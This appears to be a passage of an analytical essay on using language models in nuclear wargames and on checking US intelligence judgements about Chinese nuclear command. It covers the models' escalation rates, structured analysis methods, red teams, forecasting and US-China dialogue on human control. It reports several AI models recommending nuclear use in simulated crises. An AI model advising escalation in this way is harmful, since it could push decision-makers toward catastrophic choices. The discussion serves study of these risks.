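The figures are not directly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers only one. Even so, a reader might conclude from Jensen's results alone that GPT-5.2 is extremely reluctant to use nuclear weapons, or from Touchent's alone that it is reckless, and neither conclusion would predict what it did in the other game. A claim about how a model behaves in a nuclear crisis therefore needs to include the instructions, options and ending that the researchers gave it.

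### Testing what a rival might field

An analyst who wants to know what advice a Chinese commander might get from a model doesn't need the model to resemble Xi, so the experiments are more useful for this purpose. The analyst also has an advantage that missile analysts never had, because DeepSeek, Baidu and Zhipu have released the weights of models in Jensen's study, and an American laboratory can run exactly the same model that a Chinese university started from.

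The results are evidence against generalising about Chinese AI. Of the eight models in the study, Baidu's ERNIE recommended nuclear options least often, in 8 per cent of answers, and Zhipu's GLM most often, in 23 per cent. The American models all fell in between. An analyst who learned from an intelligence report that Chinese headquarters used "a Chinese language model" could therefore infer very little about how aggressive the advice was likely to be without knowing which model it was.

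DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent model on escalation. It answered only 25 per cent of the questions the same way in all five runs, and it mixed nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations for 42 per cent. Most of its nuclear recommendations came from questions on which it also recommended something else. Two staff officers who asked such a model the same question could give their commander opposite advice. This would make the headquarters harder to predict, even for an analyst with a perfect copy of the software.

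An American analyst is unlikely to be able to copy the PLA's model perfectly. The PLA could train the model further on its own documents, connect it to intelligence feeds and write its own instructions, and Jensen and colleagues warn that a model set up this way may behave differently from the ones they tested. Touchent's single sentence about reasoning in English shows how little it can take to change a model's behaviour. The analyst would have to guess the PLA's instructions, and might well write the ones an American headquarters would use. Running the test with several plausible sets of instructions, in Chinese, would show how much the results depend on the guess, but not whether a commander would follow the model's advice.

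Developers have already replaced the models in all these experiments, including relatively recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their exact rates of nuclear use are not a reliable guide to current models, which may be more consistent, more cautious or better at playing a role. Older results could stay relevant for longer for a rival's software, because a military that has adapted a model to its own secure network may keep using it after the developer has replaced it.

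### How armed forces are using simulations

Armed forces are experimenting with AI in wargames while researchers argue over the results. In October 2026, *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 16)* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) listed the US Naval War College's first conference on AI in wargaming and a US Marine Corps tournament that pitted people against AI. An earlier Wargaming Weekly list, *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 14)*, included a guide to China's standards for "intelligent wargaming" and an evaluation of an AI-powered adversary in a NATO game about an Arctic crisis. These are signs of interest on both sides, but they don't show that either side bases its war plans on the results.

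Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no war game involving language models should influence planning, doctrine or crisis decisions unless its designers can make a case for its safety that outsiders can audit. Matlin thinks open-ended war games are useful today for finding faults in AI systems that might influence decisions. One danger Matlin lists is "decision laundering", a term that would fit an official citing a simulated Xi in support of a policy the official already favoured.

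Matlin's rule is sensible where a simulation would count as evidence about a leader, but it may be too strict for brainstorming. An analyst could ask a model for ten reasons why Beijing might move its launchers, then look for evidence on each. The list would be useful if it included one reason the analyst had missed, even if it didn't identify which reason was right. A bad suggestion would waste little more than the time taken to reject it.

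Even then, the list may leave out the move that matters. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that a model able to mirror human decisions still would not capture how odd individual people are. In 1962 the CIA's analysts reasoned about what a sane and well-informed Soviet leader would do, and so thought it unlikely that Khrushchev would put missiles in Cuba when he was already doing so. A language model that produces the most plausible Chinese leader could repeat their mistake, and repeated runs would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

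## Checking an assessment for projection

A simulated Xi Jinping can't show whether an assessment of China rests on American assumptions, so someone has to check the reasoning. Suppose an analyst has drafted this judgement:

> China will keep a human in control of nuclear launch. Xi has promised it, the Communist Party does not share power over nuclear weapons, and no responsible government would let a machine make such a decision.

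Most specialists would probably agree with the first sentence, but a reviewer still needs to check how much of it is based on evidence about China and what it leaves out.

### Marking what comes from home

The reviewer first marks every statement that rests on how their own country does things. This includes the remark about responsible governments, because it contains no evidence about China. It doesn't even represent every American's view, since Lowther and McGiffin argued for an automated response.

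The point about the party is based on evidence about China. Under the country's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. But that rule only covers cases where the chairman is alive and can reach the missile forces.

The promise is also evidence about China, though an analyst can easily read too much into it. Shanahan cites the 2024 Biden-Xi statement as a sign of growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch. But the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and does not mention carrying it out. Finally, the reviewer marks the words "in control" because the analyst has given them their American meaning.

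This check takes an afternoon at most. It fails when the author and the reviewer share an assumption, since neither will think to mark it.

There is also good evidence that removing projection does not by itself make a judgement more accurate. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether people understand others better when told to put themselves in their place. Participants tried to read emotions from faces, spot lies and predict what their spouses liked. The instruction made them rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. Overall, their accuracy fell slightly, if it changed at all, and they sometimes became more confident.

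Projection can be the best available method when two people are alike. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which married people would have predicted their spouse's preferences more accurately if they had assumed those preferences matched their own. Chinese and American leaders may likewise both want to keep the launch decision for themselves. An analyst who marks a statement as possible projection should therefore be less confident in it, but should not assume the opposite.

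### Writing down rival hypotheses

The reviewer then asks for at least two other accounts of Chinese nuclear command that fit the same evidence. For this judgement, there are at least three possibilities:

- **Informed control:** China's leaders decide, and have enough time and information to reject what their software reports.
- **Nominal control:** the leaders formally decide, but have so little time that they would almost always follow the software.
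- **Automatic retaliation:** the leaders can switch on a system that would order a launch if they were dead, as the Soviet Union reportedly could with Perimeter.

All three are consistent with centralised command and heavy spending on early warning. Arguably, all three are also consistent with the 2024 promise, because a leader who switches on an automatic system has made a decision. The draft's evidence therefore gives little reason to prefer informed control to the other two.

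The best-known method for comparing hypotheses is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer set out in the same book as his account of mirror-imaging. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, typically from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst discards evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, adds up only the negative ratings, and judges the hypothesis with the least evidence against it to be the most likely.

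A 2004 US law made structured techniques such as ACH compulsory in intelligence work, and an official American handbook calls ACH highly effective without citing any evidence. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. About half had just trained in ACH and had to use it. All the analysts read about a detainee in a fictional region and estimated the probability that the detainee belonged to each of four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe.

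The analysts who used ACH were better at judging which facts were useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no set method. Mandel and colleagues had expected ACH not to help, partly because it doesn't count evidence in a hypothesis's favour. Under ACH, a hypothesis with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 ranks below a hypothesis with ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, although hardly any evidence supports the second.

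ACH also has no step for base rates, meaning how common each possibility was to begin with. In the tribe problem, if the four tribes had been the same size, Bayes' rule would have made the Acanda the most likely, at about 36 per cent. But only 5 per cent of the population were Acanda, which lowers the correct figure to about 8 per cent and makes the Conda the most likely, at 46 per cent. Dhami, Belton and Mandel re-examined the experiment in 2019 and found that the analysts using ACH were less likely than the others to use the base rates.

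An analyst studying China can estimate a rough base rate for automatic retaliation from all nine nuclear-armed states. The sample is small and the governments are secretive, but it is better than using the United States alone. Only the Soviet Union, whose system Russia inherited, is known to have built anything like Perimeter, so the analyst should start with a probability of perhaps one in ten rather than one in three.

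The experiment is weaker evidence against using ACH to check for projection. The researchers supplied all four hypotheses, whereas an analyst who is mirror-imaging may never think of the alternative. Filling in the table could help the analyst think of it, but the experiment did not test this. A sensible compromise is to keep the table but replace the ratings with estimates of how probable each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis, and combine those estimates with the base rates. This might take a few days, and the estimates would still be guesses.

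Mandel and colleagues had more success when they adjusted the analysts' probabilities afterwards. People often give mutually exclusive possibilities probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. An analyst might give the three Chinese hypotheses 70, 40 and 20 per cent, a total of 130. Dividing each figure by 1.3 gives about 54, 31 and 15, which add up to 100. Correcting the analysts' answers with a method of this kind and then averaging across analysts reduced the average error by 61 per cent.

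Averaging analysts' estimates works because their different mistakes partly cancel out. If every analyst in the office has made the same American assumption, the average will contain it too.

### Looking for evidence that separates them

Next, the analyst lists the predictions that are unique to each hypothesis. The entries below are judgements, and another analyst might reasonably change some of them.

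| What an analyst might observe | Informed control | Nominal control | Automatic retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drills in which commanders reject a false alarm | Likely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Warning software that recommends a launch without showing what the sensors measured | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| Rockets that broadcast launch orders, linked to sensors for nuclear explosions | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Likely |

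Writing the predictions down takes little time, but looking for the evidence can tie up a satellite or an agent that could be used for another question. The evidence may also stay hidden, since commanders are unlikely to hold a false-alarm drill where foreigners can watch. Even so, the list could help analysts notice something they would otherwise dismiss. An analyst who had already listed automatic retaliation as a possibility would have had a reason to look harder at the 1984 Perimeter test, which American intelligence tracked but thought unremarkable.

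This check fails if the analyst writes the predictions after seeing the evidence, because the analyst can then make almost any hypothesis fit. No experiment seems to have tested the check on a real rival. The nearest support is the finding that Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) helped analysts recognise useful facts, but they did not use this to estimate probabilities better, as they needed to.

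### Having someone argue China's case

A red team is a group that argues or acts as the rival would. Its members should know China's language and institutions well enough to object when an analyst has expressed an American idea in Chinese terms. They might argue that the Communist Party would never trust a launch system that an engineer could tamper with, or that the killing of Iran's leaders has made such a system more attractive.

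Having experts simply imagine the rival's point of view does not seem to work. In *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011), 27 naval postgraduate students thought about how each side in nine real conflicts would see the situation, then predicted the decisions. They were right 31 per cent of the time, and a larger group of less experienced students was right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. When groups of novices took on the roles and dealt with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time.

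Knowledge at Wharton reports a similar result from five conflicts, in which 21 game theorists scored 28 per cent and 352 students playing roles scored 61 per cent. Armstrong worked on both studies, so a replication by researchers with less of a stake in the method would be useful.

If the finding holds, a red team should play out a crisis against another team instead of writing a memo on how Beijing thinks. The studies offer less support for the idea that the players must be experts, because the successful ones were students. But *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) recommends players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent, which is a reason to prefer Chinese speakers who have worked with Chinese officials. Such people are scarce, and those who have lived in China longest may find it hardest to get a security clearance. Even a method that is right 60 per cent of the time has a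 high error rate for judgements about nuclear war.

A red team can also fail because of its instructions. Team B was asked whether a good case could be made for a more threatening Soviet Union, and it made one. A reviewer can avoid this by having the team argue for all three hypotheses, including the most reassuring, before anyone says which they believe.

### Forecasting with dates and keeping score

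Analysts can only find out how good their judgement is by making forecasts that turn out clearly right or wrong. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

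Waiting for a nuclear launch is not an acceptable way to test a forecast, so the analyst has to forecast related events that outsiders can observe. For example, the analyst might forecast that by the end of 2027 China will publish a definition of human control that covers early warning, or that the Pentagon's report for 2028 will describe Chinese forces as able to launch on warning.

Scoring analysts' forecasts has already revealed a fault that they would have had trouble noticing in themselves. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Mandel and Barnes, which found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident. Moving the forecasts closer to 0 or 100 per cent removed much of the error. An analyst who responds to worries about projection by hedging everything may therefore end up less accurate.

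Scoring forecasts could also show directly whether an analyst is projecting. The analyst would separate forecasts that Beijing will act as Washington would from forecasts that it will act differently. If Beijing takes the American-style actions less often than predicted, the analyst is probably projecting. If it takes them more often, the analyst has overcorrected and is treating China as more foreign than it is.

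The main drawback of scoring analysts' forecasts is that a useful record takes years to build. If an analyst gives each of 20 events a 70 per cent chance, about 14 should happen, but 12 or 16 would be unremarkable. Analysts can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. And an analyst who is good at predicting Chinese white papers may have no special insight into what Xi would do if he had ten minutes to decide.

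### The judgement after the checks

After these checks, the draft might read as follows. The probabilities are illustrative.

Until at least the end of 2030, China's leaders are very unlikely (about 5 per cent) to let software order a nuclear launch while they are alive and able to communicate. The main evidence is the party's centralised control of nuclear weapons, and official promises add little. There is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that China has, or will build, a system that would order retaliation if its leaders were killed, but there is almost no direct evidence either way. Evidence that China had linked rockets that broadcast launch orders to sensors that detect nuclear explosions would greatly raise this estimate. It is not known whether the leaders would have time to question a warning that AI had helped produce. Chinese officials may also mean something different by "human control"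 than Americans do.

The revised version is longer and less comfortable to read, and a busy official might prefer the original. But someone planning a conventional war could conclude from the original that cutting off China's leaders would prevent a nuclear launch, which the revised version does not imply.

### Asking the rival

All of these checks rework information the analyst already has. In their final experiment, Eyal and colleagues found that people judged the other person more accurately when they talked to them. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people judge other minds, also recommends asking directly as the most widely effective method, although governments have more reason to lie than the people in these studies did. The review adds that people seem largely unable to tell when their method works, so an analyst's confidence in a red team or a simulation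 is a poor guide to its value.

American and Chinese experts have discussed military AI since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The participants found early on that without shared definitions they could not understand each other's views precisely. Each side wrote its own parallel list of terms, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. For an analyst, two lists are more useful than one agreed list because they show where the two sides' definitions differ.

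According to Brookings (2025), the experts had also agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions, and they did so before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in November 2024. The idea therefore had some support among Chinese experts before the summit, though this doesn't prove that the dialogue led to the statement.

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University set out proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describes them. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit limits that would stop AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems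 on its own, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed any of these proposals.

A shared definition would stop the two countries from using the same words for different amounts of autonomy. It may be a long way off, since Jiang says in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that researchers still need to study real military systems to work out what the phrase means in practice. But negotiating a definition would produce evidence even if the talks failed. An American could ask whether an officer who has ten seconds to approve a recommendation is in control, and the answer would help distinguish informed control from nominal control.

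The limits on attacking nuclear command systems would reveal less about China's greatest fear because a president could still order such an attack, as under the promises of human control. If Chinese officials asked for a ban on all such attacks, whoever ordered them, that would suggest they worry more about American intentions than about runaway software.

The hotline could help if one side's defensive software responded to suspicious activity and the other side took the response for an attack. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts it would work. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023, and Freeman says officials will not talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An American who assumed an innocent government would answer could easily mistake this silence for guilt. Routine test calls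 would at least show who may answer and how long it takes, so that analysts could compare a silence during a crisis with the usual response.

### Whether to believe the answers

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes talks and hotlines of this kind as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. The two governments took some of these steps at the Washington summit in September 2026. According to the American account, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In its own account, China mentioned continuing dialogue and said that AI must stay under human control. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that there was no formal AI agreement. Lonergan points out that the new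 arrangements do not amount to arms control because they include no means of enforcement or verification.

An obvious objection is that, without verification, China could use the talks to deceive. It might describe safeguards it does not have, or send officials who sincerely repeat the false account they have been given. Egypt's deception of Israel before the 1973 war worked because it matched what Israeli military intelligence already believed, that Egypt would not attack until it had adequate air power. American analysts would be similarly tempted to believe a Chinese account of human control that closely resembled the American one. Demanding proof is also difficult, because greater assurance requires exposing more secrets. Daley (2026) describes this trade-off in *Proving the Negative*, drawing on the history of arms control.

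An analyst doesn't have to believe a disclosure to learn from it. A detailed account of how officers handle a false alarm is riskier to fake than a general promise, because analysts can compare it with exercises, textbooks and what other officials say, and any contradiction would be informative. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the military effects of AI depend more on organisations than on any individual model. If so, negotiators can learn a good deal by asking about training and procedures, which China may be more willing to discuss than its software.

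Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would let American observers watch a false-alarm drill in 30 per cent of cases where its leaders had informed control and 10 per cent of cases where they did not. The likelihood ratio would be 3, compared with about 1.2 for a promise. An analyst who had put the probability of informed control at 50 per cent would raise it to 75 per cent if China allowed the observation. The PLA could still stage the drill, so the second figure is not zero, and no drill could rule out a separate system for ordering retaliation after the leaders were dead.
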